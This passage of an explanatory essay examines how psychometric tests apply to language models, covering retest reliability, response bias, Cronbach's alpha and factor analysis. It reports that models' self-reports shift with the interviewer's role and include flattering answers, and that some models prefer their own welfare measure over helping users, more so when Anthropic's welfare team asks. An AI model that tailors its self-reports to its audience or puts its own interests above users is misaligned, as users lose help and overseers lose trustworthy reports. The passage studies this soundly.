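The average for the distant style leaves out one session in which the model refused to answer the items. In all 100 sessions the models could name the questionnaire when asked, yet some averages were close to zero and others were in the range for moderate anxiety, so recognising the test does not by itself determine the score. A model may recognise a test and still answer in whatever way suits the conversation, such as giving flattering answers in a personality survey or reporting problems as a client talking to a sympathetic therapist.

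These changes are much larger than one would expect from a person. Someone with no anxiety might admit to slightly more worry with a kind interviewer, but would not usually go from no symptoms to moderate anxiety. The interviewer did not ask for anxious answers, but the role of client encourages them, and accepting the role seems to matter. Claude repeatedly declined it and said that the questionnaires did not measure any inner experience.

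Khadangi and colleagues argue that a stable "alignment conflict schema" lies beneath these changes. The three models kept returning to themes such as training, evaluation and constraints, even in fresh conversations, when certain words were forbidden, or when a performance review replaced therapy. But several of these themes reflect facts about chatbots, and a model asked about its past or its limitations can hardly avoid mentioning training and rules. In the distant interviews, talk of shame and other feelings almost disappeared, while these technical themes remained. This suggests that the models consistently describe what they are, but that the interviewer mostly determines whether they describe it as suffering.

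### Who is asking

A single sentence about the person asking can also change a model's choices. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and behaviour, Anthropic describes having models choose between two situations. In one, Anthropic adopts a welfare measure that the model had earlier suggested for itself. In the other, the model gives a user minor help, such as saving several hours of work. The table shows how often three models chose the welfare measure.

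| Model | Plain question | Question from Anthropic's model welfare team | Note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 per cent | 83 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 per cent | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 per cent | 45 per cent | 57 per cent |

One sentence in the system card swaps Mythos Preview's last two figures, but the rest of the text supports the order given here.

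Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer only 8 per cent of the time. Yet mentioning the welfare team raised its rate of choosing the welfare measure by 24 percentage points. A researcher who varied only the wording would have missed this effect, and could have wrongly expected the 59 per cent rate to hold when someone from the welfare team asked.

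The three models kept the same order under every version of the question, so the claim that Mythos Preview chooses its own welfare over minor help more often than Sonnet 4.6 does is more reliable than any single percentage. But the gap between those two models changed with the wording, and was 19 points with the plain question and 38 when the welfare team asked. The choice also depended heavily on the alternative. When the other option was sparing someone a minor harm, such as an insult, Mythos Preview chose its own welfare only 12 per cent of the time, even with the welfare team asking.

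## What repeating a test shows about a person and about a model

If a score depends on the wording, the task and the person asking, repeating the test seems a natural way to find out how much of the score is stable. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as their average over endless repetitions of the test, although in practice memory, learning and fatigue would affect the later answers.

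### The man who forgot the question

Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who wrote the classic 1968 textbook on the theory, got around this with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erasing his memory of the question each time. Mr Brown is not certain how he feels, so his answer varies. If he answers favourably 70 per cent of the time over a very long series, his true score on the question is 0.7.

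Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that the brainwashing must undo learning and fatigue as well as memory, in effect returning Mr Brown to the same moment in time. Borsboom also mentions an alternative from William Rozeboom, who imagined making many replicas of a person and testing them all.

Psychologists could only imagine these procedures, but anyone with access to a language model can nearly carry them out. A new conversation replaces the brainwashing, and copies of the same weights can serve as the replicas. If the model answers with a single digit and researchers can see the probability it assigns to each digit, they can calculate the true score without repeating the test, as with the score of 3.35 for the party item discussed earlier.

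Mr Brown's answers vary because he is undecided, but a model's answers vary because software draws them at random, using settings the researcher controls. If the party item's true score is 3.35 at a temperature of 1, it is 3 at a temperature of 0, even with the same weights and prompt.

### Why the average need not be the value of a trait

Psychology took the idea that errors average out from astronomy. When astronomers measure the position of a distant planet many times, the readings differ slightly, but the planet has one position that does not depend on the readings. The average reading should be close to that position if errors in either direction are equally likely. This assumption could be false, depending on the telescope and the weather.

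Borsboom's main criticism is that Lord and Novick reversed this reasoning. They could not observe a long series of independent answers, so they defined the true score as the average of an imaginary one. The errors then average to zero by definition, whatever the test measures, and there need not be anything real, like the planet, for the true score to describe.

He gives an example in which a true score differs from the quantity of interest. Suppose a test for Alzheimer's disease reports 1 for "disease" and 0 for "no disease". It detects 80 per cent of patients who have the disease and wrongly reports it in 30 per cent of those who don't. A patient with the disease then has a true score of 0.8 and one without it has a true score of 0.3, although the disease is either present or absent. Repeating the test would estimate these two numbers more precisely but would not move them closer to 1 and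 0.

A true score can also exist when a test measures no quantity of interest. Borsboom imagines a test that adds up a person's answers to "I would like to be a military leader", an arithmetic problem and "I am over six feet tall", then multiplies the sum by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test. The test would probably be highly reliable too, because scores would differ a great deal between people but hardly change when the same person retook it. Similarly, a model that tends to choose option B whatever the question has a true score for choosing B, which researchers can estimate as precisely as they like.

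This argument shows that evidence for a trait has to come from somewhere other than the true score, for example from a latent-variable model that makes testable predictions. It doesn't show that people or models lack traits, or that adding up answers is wrong. Borsboom later co-wrote *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2025), which argues that sum scores should remain central to psychological testing.

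The problem also affects AI tests that don't measure personality. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most evaluations of AI systems rely on classical test theory without acknowledging it. But averaging a model's scores over repeated runs gives its true score for one prompt only. Borsboom argues that a true score is defined by a specific test, and a reworded questionnaire is, strictly speaking, a different test.

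### Three kinds of retest

When psychologists retest people, they usually wait days or weeks. By then, people have partly forgotten their first answers and their mood has probably changed. If they still rank in the same order, their scores must reflect something that lasts longer than memory of the answers or mood. The interval is a compromise, because memory can inflate the agreement after a day and real change can reduce it after a year. Borsboom notes that classical test theory offers no way to choose the interval.

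Researchers use "retest" to mean running the same prompt on a model again, giving it the same test in another context, or giving the test to a later version of the model. The table compares these three procedures with a human retest.

| | Person, two weeks later | Same prompt run again | Same test, other context | Same test, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the first answers | Partly faded | None in a fresh conversation | None, unless the context includes them | None, but the training data may include the test |
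| Mood | Probably different | Nothing comparable changes | Earlier text can have a similar effect | Nothing comparable changes if the prompt is the same |
| Passage of time | Two weeks of experience | No effect on the weights | No effect on the weights | New training |
| Likely reasons for a different score | Error, mood or lasting change | Random sampling | Context, plus sampling | New training, plus sampling |

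A person's circumstances change between two sittings of a test. They might sleep badly or have an argument before the second, so similar scores show some stability across such changes. Running the same prompt again doesn't vary a model's circumstances, so high agreement between runs is much weaker evidence of a stable disposition than the same agreement between a person's two sittings. The closest equivalent for a model is to give the test in a range of ordinary contexts, which varies the circumstances while keeping the weights fixed.

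In *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024) repeatedly gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in nine languages and obtained 695 usable results. Its average agreeableness, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.13 in English and 3.17 in Spanish. Language accounted for 61 per cent of the variance in agreeableness and 14 to 32 per cent of the variance in each of the other traits. They concluded that models at the time did not develop a consistent core personality.

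The differences are large, but the model may not account for all of them. Each trait had only two items, so a slight change of meaning in one translation could move the score considerably. Ye and colleagues describe this as a dual challenge for the whole field, since both the test and the model may be unstable. GPT-3 also often failed to give numerical answers in the Asian languages, which left fewer than 30 results for each.

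A later version of a model may not count as the same respondent in a retest. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines test-retest reliability as the stability of scores when researchers give a test again to "the same entity on separate occasions". Two versions of a model may have the same name but completely different weights. A difference between their scores helps show what the new training did, but it does not show that the old version was unstable. Similar scores are not clear evidence of stability either, because both versions may have learned from texts that contain the questionnaire.

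### Perfect agreement on an arbitrary score

Suppose a model always answers 4 to "I am full of energy" and always answers 2 to an equivalent sentence, such as "I have a lot of energy". A researcher who runs either version a hundred times will get the same answer every time, but will report an energetic model if they use the first version and a lethargic one if they use the second.

Neither researcher can discover the problem by collecting more runs. Each wording gives the same score on every run, so the estimated error is zero, but changing the wording moves the score by two points on a five-point scale. If both wordings are equally legitimate, the best single figure is their average of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 for the choice of wording, even though the model never answers 3 to either wording.

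Lin cites a similar result for moral questions. In a 2025 study, Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the GPT models' moral preferences reversed. A model could express the same preference in a thousand runs with one set of labels and still reverse it with the other.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same point about models that grade other models' answers. Rerunning a grader with a fixed prompt measures only sampling noise, but a company that uses the grader is also subject to the effects of the phrasing it chose. In a small pilot, a grader gave 20 answers identical scores on two occasions. In the main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether answers made each of ten specific points, and it marked 10.4 per cent of the missing points as present. A grader that makes the same mistakes on every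 run can still give identical scores each time.

Conversely, disagreement between runs does not show that anything has changed. With the probabilities given earlier for the party item, two runs of the same prompt would produce the same digit only about 30 per cent of the time, even though the expected score would be the same in both.

### People and models on reworded questionnaires

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave people and models the same questionnaires. Sixty Chinese-speaking adults aged 18 to 30 completed the Big Five Inventory-2 and three reworded versions of it, and repeated all four two weeks later. They also took a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into personality types, and two reworded versions of it. Four models completed each questionnaire 100 times with a fixed prompt.

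The people's two sets of scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the trait and the version. For the models, Wang and colleagues calculated means and variances instead of correlations. The variances ranged from 0.97 to 14.6 across versions. They concluded that models are significantly less stable than people, whose individual variance they describe as close to zero.

The data do not support that comparison. A correlation and a variance are different quantities, so one has to convert them first. On the Big Five Inventory-2, each trait total runs from 12 to 60. Suppose people's totals have a standard deviation of 9 points, or 0.75 per item, which is typical of human samples. Their variance is then 81, and the part that does not carry over from one sitting to the next is

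(1 − r) × 81

where r is the retest correlation. For the original questionnaire, r ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, which gives variances of about 19 to 8. GPT-4o's variances on the same questionnaire were 1.4 to 5.1 and those of DeepSeek, a large Chinese model, were 1.7 to 5.9. Only Llama 3.1 8B, with 8.4 to 11.9, varied about as much as people. The larger models were therefore probably steadier from run to run than people were over two weeks, as one would expect when nothing in the models' circumstances changes.

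The reworded versions are more informative. In the first, respondents say how similar they are to a person with a given trait, in the second whether a description of them is accurate, and in the third how often the statement applies. The table shows GPT-4o's conscientiousness totals.

| Version | Mean of 100 runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, agree or disagree | 55.1 | 1.2 |
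| Similarity to a described person | 52.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy of a description | 57.4 | 1.3 |
| Frequency, never to always | 48.7 | 1.9 |

Scores on the accuracy and frequency versions differ by 8.7 points, more than four times the standard deviation across runs of either version. This resembles the example of the model that always answers 4 or 2, but these versions are less clearly equivalent, because "I am always a person who lacks imagination" is an odd sentence and "always" is a stronger answer than "strongly agree".

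Wang and colleagues report that people answered the four versions much more consistently, with intraclass correlations between versions of 0.88 to 0.93 for the Big Five traits. But their calculation ignores any difference between versions that affects everyone equally. If all 60 people had scored six points lower on the frequency version, the correlations would not have changed, whereas the same shift in GPT-4o counts as inconsistency.

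Treating the four models as respondents makes the comparison with people fairer. Their average conscientiousness scores on the original and frequency versions correlate at 0.78, even though Llama's total rose by 10 points and GPT-4o's fell by 6. Four respondents are far too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation shows that part of the apparent gap between people and models comes from the choice of statistic.

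### Two sittings, five days apart

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić were among the first researchers to calculate retest coefficients for models, in *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-3 a set of personality and political questionnaires on 9 and 14 December 2022. In June 2024 they added six other models, again testing each one twice, five days apart. They prompted each model to pretend to be a human.

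Agreement between repeated tests ranged from none to perfect. Llama 3 showed at least fair agreement on 17 of 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16, GPT-3.5 on 14, GPT-4 on six and Gemini on five. GPT-4's answers matched its earlier ones less than expected by chance on seven scales. Bodroža and colleagues concluded that models differ in how reliably they can simulate stable personality characteristics.

They call this temporal stability, but they also report that no model was updated between the sittings. The weights and prompts were the same, so the five days could not have had any effect. The study compares two random samples from each model, which is a rerun in the terms of the table above.

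Bodroža and colleagues compared one model's answers to the different items of a scale, whereas retest correlations in human research compare many respondents' scores on the scale. Their coefficient is therefore high when the model gave high answers to the same items both times. Most scales had only 6 to 16 items, so the estimates are very imprecise. For GPT-4's extraversion on the Big Five Inventory-2, one coefficient was 0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.56.

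This method can also make a model with steady answers look unreliable. GPT-3 and Mixtral each gave a single answer to all seven items about public self-consciousness at both sittings, so there was no variation to correlate and the coefficient was undefined. If a model answers 2 to every item the first time and changes one answer to 3 the second time, six of the seven answers are identical but the coefficient is 0. Bodroža and colleagues count public self-consciousness among the least reliable scales, and in at least some models this may be because the answers hardly varied between items.

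They criticise two earlier groups for reporting only the standard deviations of repeated scores, without a reliability coefficient. For a single model, however, the standard deviation is more informative because it directly shows how much the score varies between runs and does not depend on differences between items.

### Temperature 0 and silent updates

Runs often differ even at a temperature of 0, which should make them identical. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions inside the model.

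These differences are tiny and matter only when two options are almost equally likely. Models that write out their reasoning are more affected, since a single different word early on can change everything that follows. This noise is usually small compared with the effects of wording, but researchers still have to check whether a model gives identical answers at temperature 0.

A bigger difficulty is that companies may update a model without changing the product's name, so "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" alone would not identify a respondent. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), Lin lists these silent updates among the common reasons why researchers cannot replicate a study. He asks researchers to record the provider, the exact version, the settings and the date of every query. Zhu recorded the grader's exact version, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001,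 in which the last eight digits are a date.

A newer version of a model may not repeat its answers even if an older one did. In Bodroža and colleagues' study, the agreement between the two sittings for extraversion on the Big Five Inventory-2 was 0.81 for GPT-3.5, −0.03 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for GPT-4o, though these figures are imprecise.

Researchers can check for unannounced updates to a model by repeating a fixed set of prompts at intervals. GPT-4o's conscientiousness total had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a change of half a point would be undetectable. With 100 runs on each date, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.17 points, and the same change would be easy to detect. Researchers would then know that something had changed,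 but not whether it was the weights or the system prompt.

### Why a retest correlation needs a population

Giving one model the same test twice produces two totals for each trait. Each pair of totals is a single point on a graph, and a correlation needs several points. Pairing up 100 runs supplies more points but does not help, because independent runs of the same prompt differ only through noise, like the perfect clones described earlier. The expected correlation is therefore zero even if the scores barely change.

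The coefficient across several models depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. The agreeableness scores that Wang and colleagues reported for the original questionnaire are a good example.

| Model | Mean agreeableness | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 57.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 38.3 | 8.7 |

For DeepSeek and GPT-4o alone, the variance of the true scores is about 0.37 and the average error variance is 1.93, so the reliability of a single run is 0.37/2.30, or 0.16. Adding the two small models raises the true variance to about 109 and the average error variance to 5.5, so reliability rises to 0.95. Reliability rises even though the added models are much less steady than the first two, because they score almost 20 points lower and this difference is much larger than the noise.

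Hedge, Powell and Sumner call the human version of this problem the reliability paradox. They studied classic laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and take longer when the word names a different colour. Almost everyone shows this effect, which makes it easy to replicate but may also mean that people differ too little in its size for a retest to rank them reliably. Retest reliabilities in their study ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were lower than the tasks' popularity would suggest.

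Modern assistants may well be in a similar position. Their developers train them towards much the same helpful manner, so their scores can be both stable and close together. A low retest correlation among them would then reflect their similarity rather than erratic behaviour in any one of them. It would still be a good reason not to publish a ranking of their personalities based on one run each.

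Zhu's simulations show how large the same effect can be for a coefficient of internal consistency, the equivalent of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores. Zhu kept the grader's error rate at 4.7 per cent and changed only how much the graded answers differed in quality. The coefficient rose from 0.01 for answers of equal quality to 0.68 for answers of very different quality. For the real answers, the coefficient was 0.522 with the grader's verdicts and 0.523 with error-free verdicts.

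This makes fixed thresholds for reliability risky. Zhu criticises a 2026 study by Choi and colleagues for judging graders unfit when their reliability fell short of 0.7, since the same model could pass or fail depending on the answers it graded. Similarly, a retest coefficient for a personality test is hard to interpret without a list of the models it was calculated across. The standard deviation between runs can be interpreted without that list, but it applies only to the prompt and settings used.

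## Why a model's answers can agree with each other without measuring a trait

Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by repeating it or by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting. Language models often score very well on alpha, and the strongest published case for measuring their personality relies partly on it.

### The case for valid scores

Alpha, like a retest correlation, requires respondents who differ from each other. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, created such respondents with prompts. They told Google's PaLM models to answer as a person described in a few short sentences, for example someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums and has a peanut allergy. They combined 50 of these descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250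 simulated respondents. Each respondent was a fixed combination of prompt parts, so the researchers could give it several tests and correlate the scores as they would with people.

Every respondent took two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items from the IPIP and one with 44, as well as 11 tests of related qualities such as mood and aggression. Each item had its own prompt. The researchers expected two tests of the same trait to agree (convergent validity) and to agree more than tests of different traits do (discriminant validity). They also expected the Big Five scores to relate to scores on the other 11 tests as they do in people (criterion validity).

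The table shows average results for four of the models. "Flan" marks models with instruction training, and the number gives billions of weights.

| Model | Correlation between two tests of the same trait | Margin over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The researchers required a margin of at least 0.40, which only the two larger Flan models in the table reached. Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 in the model without instruction tuning and averaged in the mid to high 0.90s in instruction-tuned models of the same size. In the largest model, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, and higher agreeableness went with lower aggression, as it does in people.

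Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that some models' scores are reliable and valid under specific prompts. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School reports in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that the work now covers 18 models, and calls it the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots.

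Response bias alone cannot easily explain these results, because roughly half of the items in the longer questionnaire are reverse-keyed. But the respondents were personas that differed only in the prompts given to the same model, so a high alpha shows that the model portrays a given persona consistently from item to item. It doesn't show that the model has a trait of its own without an assigned persona, or that the test can distinguish between models.

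*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for 11 models. With personas, their average alphas on the 44-item questionnaire ranged from 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as people's. When the researchers varied a grid of parameters instead of personas, GPT-4o-mini's alphas were close to zero because its answers hardly varied.

### Separating trait from bias

To find out whether models themselves differ in a trait, researchers have to treat each model as one respondent. Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff did this in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They start from an equation for a single answer:

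x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

(answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise)

The midpoint m is 3 on a five-point scale, and θ is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive if the respondent leans towards the high end of the scale and negative if towards the low end.

Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's average raw answers are then

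forward-keyed items: F = θ + b

reverse-keyed items: R = 2m − θ + b

A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. Half the difference between the two averages therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones. It tends to agree both that it is the life of the party and that it doesn't talk a lot. Its estimated trait level is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8.

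A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.0, which looks extraverted. Using only the reverse-keyed items would give a score of 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, which looks introverted. The 1.6-point gap is twice the bias.

The equation also predicts a pattern across respondents. If they differ mostly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mostly in bias, F and R will rise and fall together. Provided that trait and bias are independent, the covariance is

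Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

With enough items for the noise to be negligible, F and R each have a variance of Var(b) + Var(θ). Their correlation is therefore

ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

and the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. If the correlation is zero, for example, trait and bias contribute equally.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and the other ten were commercial, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation with the temperature set to 0.

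For neuroticism, forward and reverse averages correlated at −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9 per cent of the variance between people and 84 per cent of the variance between models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 per cent between models.

Five of the models answered every item with the same number, which is pure bias. Without them, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.74, which still puts the share of bias at 78 to 87 per cent.

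These shares depend on how much respondents differ in the trait and how biased they are. Suppose the bias has a variance of 0.1 among both people and models, but the trait has a variance of 0.6 among people and only 0.02 among models. Bias then accounts for 14 per cent of the variance between people and 83 per cent of the variance between models, although the models are no more biased than the people. The models in the study clustered near the middle of every trait, so the similarity between models probably explains some of the contrast with people.

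The size of the bias is more informative about individual models. The commercial models' typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion. Open models were more biased, and their bias declined only slightly with model size. Half of the models in the size comparison had no more than about 7.5 billion weights, so the main figures apply more to small models than to the assistants most people use. Forward and reverse averages also correlated positively among the ten commercial models, but more weakly, and ten models are too few for a firm conclusion.

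Meyer and colleagues also compared scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for both personality and risk-taking. The gap was larger for every model than for the "average human", a profile averaged over thousands of people. This comparison favors people, because in an average one person's tendency to agree cancels another's tendency to disagree. A single person's profile would probably also change more with the choice of items than the average does.

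The source of the models' bias is unclear. Training on human feedback might make models agree too readily, and earlier evidence fitted this explanation. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models a 50-item IPIP questionnaire and compared them with more than a million people. All three models tended to agree with opposite statements. Converted to the scale used here, the bias was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose bias was close to the 0.8 in the example. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89 per cent of the people.

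In the larger sample, however, some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. A general tendency to agree cannot explain both, and Meyer and colleagues offer no other explanation. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire, so it was not random noise, but it was less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks.

### How a shared bias produces a high alpha

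Cronbach's alpha, for answers with equal variances, depends on the number of items k and the average correlation r̄ between them after reverse scoring:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The formula for alpha doesn't depend on why the items correlate. Suppose the answers to each of ten items have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is noise and 0.6 comes from consistent differences between respondents. The table gives alpha for three possible sources of those differences.

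| Source of the consistent differences | Ten forward-keyed items | Five forward-keyed, five reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Trait and bias equally | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Bias only | 0.94 | −1.67 |

If all ten items are forward-keyed, every pair correlates at 0.6, and alpha is 6/6.4, or 0.94, whatever the source of the correlation. If five items are reverse-keyed instead, reverse scoring turns a bias towards high answers into high scores on the forward-keyed items and low scores on the other five. When bias is the only source, the 20 pairs of items with the same key still correlate at 0.6, but the 25 mixed pairs correlate at −0.6. The average correlation is about −0.07, which makes alpha negative. True reliability cannot be negative, so a negative alpha suggests that the items do not measure one thing in the same direction.

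Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the extent to which a test separates a trait from a response bias. It is greatest when half the items are reverse-keyed. The idea also applies to choices between gambles. A model that tends to pick option B will look like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier gamble, but not if the riskier gamble is B in half of the problems and A in the other half.

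To test how much this matters, they added 24 measures of risk-taking, both questionnaires and choice tasks, that 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. With the five personality scales, this made 29 instruments, ranging from those with every item keyed in the same direction to those split evenly between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between items in the models' answers (a correlation of −0.95). The relationship was weaker in people's answers (−0.41).

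On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked very consistent. The average correlation between items was 0.61, higher than people's, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one choice task. People's answers stayed consistent on balanced tests, so the reverse-keyed items were not meaningless.

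The researchers repeated the analysis under ten conditions. They kept earlier items in the conversation or left them out, read the models' probabilities instead of their written answers, and reversed the answer scale. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Many reverse-keyed items contain negations, which the models might have misread, but the relation between forward and reverse averages hardly changed when the researchers used only reverse-keyed personality items without negations.

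This is strong evidence that a high alpha on an unbalanced test shows almost nothing about a trait in these models. The claim that reliability vanishes on balanced tests is less secure for long scales. Suppose trait, bias and noise account for 10, 50 and 40 per cent of the variance in each answer. Bias then makes up 83 per cent of the consistent differences, about what the study found. On a balanced scale with 60 items, the average correlation between items would be only 0.09, but alpha would be 0.86, because the bias cancels out in the total while the small trait differences add up. A long balanced scale could therefore rank the models quite reliably, even if they differ little in the trait.

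Balanced keys are also the main remedy that Meyer and colleagues propose, together with statistical models that estimate bias separately. They suggest reversing the direction of the answer scale for only half the items as an easier method, though nobody has tested it yet. Reversing it for all items doesn't help, because the bias still pushes every answer the same way.

Neither method guarantees that what remains is a trait. A model that describes itself flatteringly will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, so the equation counts its flattery as agreeableness. The equation also leaves out other habits, such as preferring the ends of the scale or the middle. The researchers acknowledge these limits and note that they studied only personality and risk-taking, in models without personas. They think the results could also mean that human items such as "I like to go to parties"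 are unsuitable for finding a model's dispositions, so they do not conclude that models have none.

### Do the items form the same five traits?

Balanced keys can show that answers depend on what the items say, but not whether the items measure the same qualities as they do in people. Psychologists study that question with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers vary together. In human answers to the Big Five Inventory-2, the items form five groups that match the five traits, and within each group, answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items vary in opposite directions.

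Sühr and colleagues looked for this structure in the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 100 personas as respondents. None of the models reproduced the five groups. GPT-4's answers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent, and the other two models' answers hardly did. The models' average alphas were still between 0.70 and 0.94, compared with 0.87 for people. Viewed alone, those alphas would have looked like good reliability.

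They also used the comparative fit index (CFI) to measure how much better the expected structure fits the answers than the assumption that the items are unrelated. A perfect fit gives 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.95. For the full five-trait structure, the index was between 0.24 and 0.58 in the models. It was 0.71, also below the usual standard, in a human sample that had answered a different questionnaire.

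Another comparison in the same study is harder to interpret. With one factor per trait, the fit was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people. With each trait divided into three narrower parts, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. A statistical model with three related parts includes the one-factor model as a special case, so it should have fit GPT-4's answers about as well or better. The analysis of GPT-4's answers may have treated the parts as unrelated, which would make the comparison with people unfair.

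*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) found clearer signs of bias. It compared 365 people in the United Kingdom with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a 60-item test of six personality traits. In the human data, the items grouped largely as the theory predicts. In both models' data, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. A response bias would produce such a factor because it shifts the scores of all these items in the same direction after reverse scoring.

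Their results also show that average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have seemed like a safety concern. But its cruelty scores correlated positively with its scores on honesty and humility (0.40), whereas the correlation among people was negative (−0.33). Runs that scored higher on both probably differed from other runs in which part of the answer scale they used. Because all the runs came from the same model, these results provide little evidence about differences between models.

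Such findings matter for measurement invariance. In the earlier equation for one item, X = α + λξ + ε, comparing how the trait affects answers in people and models requires the loading λ to be the same in both. Comparing average scores also requires the same baseline α. If models tend to answer 0.3 points higher on every item, a model will outscore an equally extraverted person on a test with only forward-keyed items. Sühr and colleagues could not formally test invariance because the test requires the five-trait structure to fit each group reasonably well.

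Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, repeated the search for structure with 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires were suitable for describing a language model, and found that the original human items were not but some versions adapted for models were. They then gave the best questionnaire to all the models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

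A share of 3 per cent would make a single score almost useless for comparing models. If the remaining variance were independent noise, the formula for the reliability of an average implies that researchers would need to average about 130 scores to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Training may partly explain why four traits merged into a single factor. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave more socially desirable answers than the corresponding base models. If training makes a model appear more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic at once, these scores will correlate strongly across a sample that contains both base and instruction-tuned models. The single factor would then measure how far training has moved a model towards a well-behaved assistant. This could be a real difference between models, but not four separate personality traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric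 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which used a questionnaire written for models, did find five replicable factors, though they differ from the Big Five.

### Human groups also fail these tests

Some researchers object that factor analysis holds models to a standard that human responses often fail to meet. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites cross-cultural research in which the fit index for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90 across countries. In a study of 12 East Asian and northern European countries, full invariance was hard to achieve, but researchers could still make meaningful comparisons after adjusting for some of the differences.

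Bai and colleagues want to use models to simulate human populations. They argue that a strict test of structure is too fine-grained for that purpose, because it rejects every current model without showing which ones are becoming more humanlike. Instead, they compare the age trends in simulated personalities with those in human data.

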